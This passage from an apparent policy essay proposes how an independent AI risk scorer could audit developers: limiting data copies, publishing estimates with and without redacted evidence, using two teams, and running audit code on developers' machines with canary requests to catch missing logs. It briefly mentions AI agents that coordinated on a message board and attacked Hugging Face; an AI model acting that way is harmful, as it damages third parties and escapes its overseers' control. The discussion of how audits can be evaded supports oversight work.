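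Penalties for leaks would deter the scorer's staff but not outside hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key to an account for publicly available AI systems, and later probed METR's public infrastructure. They could in principle have accessed some sensitive output from AI systems, although METR believes they didn't. A scorer holding every developer's secrets would be a much more attractive target than METR, so it should copy as little data as possible and read the rest on the developers' premises.

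### Saying what each redaction changes

California already requires developers to justify each redaction, and METR's review shows that an outsider can check those justifications without revealing what was redacted. But they don't tell readers how much the hidden information affects the scorer's estimate. The scorer could therefore publish its estimate twice, once with the confidential evidence and once without it. If the estimate were $110 million with the evidence and $200 million without it, readers would know that $90 million of the reduction depended on a test they couldn't see.

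This could let someone who knew the $100 million baseline work out that the filter stopped 90 percent of attackers, just as a tax estimate can reveal its secret inputs. If the 90 percent figure were sensitive, the scorer could instead report that the confidential evidence lowered the estimate by "more than a quarter".

Whether a redaction matters also depends on the reader's question. OpenAI removed some details of how it trained and used the system behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The missing details may not have affected the investigators' seven answers, but they would matter to anyone asking why the system behaved as it did.

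### Two teams with full access

An AI risk scorer could help outsiders judge disputes like the one over the bioterrorism assessment by giving two teams the same files and having each finish its estimate before seeing the other's. If one team estimated $110 million and the other $160 million, the public would learn how much the result depended on judgement, and the teams could publish the assumption behind the difference.

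Agreement would be less informative, because the same missing logs could mislead both teams. They might also make the same mistakes if they used the same AI system to read the files. Using a rival developer's system would avoid that, but the teams would have to send it the first developer's secrets. They could instead run a freely downloadable system on the first developer's own computers.

A second team would also add expense. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in six days they used about $400,000 worth of computing services, which OpenAI provided for free. Congress would have to pay for such services if it wanted the teams to be independent of the developers. Using two teams would make sense only for the few estimates that could decide whether a developer may release a system.

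### Running the scorer's code inside the developer

The scorer may not need to see usage logs at all. It could write a program that counts, for example, how many accounts repeatedly asked for help with a cyberattack, and the developer could run the program on its own computers and return only the totals. The scorer could also publish the program for anyone to criticize. The program would have to leave out very small counts, which might identify someone.

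The weakness is that the developer would control both the data and the computer. It might leave out some logs on purpose or by accident, as Anthropic could have done with its contractors' conversations. The scorer could test for this by sending harmless but recognizable requests through ordinary accounts beforehand. If it sent 200 and the program found only 150, the logs would be missing about a quarter of that kind of traffic. The test would work only if the developer couldn't tell which accounts belonged to the scorer, and it wouldn't detect logs missing from channels the scorer didn't know existed.

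The method also suits simple counts better than investigations. A program could have counted the messages on the agents' board, but someone had to read them to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. A scorer could use programs for routine yearly figures and send people to investigate when a figure changed unexpectedly or a serious incident occurred.
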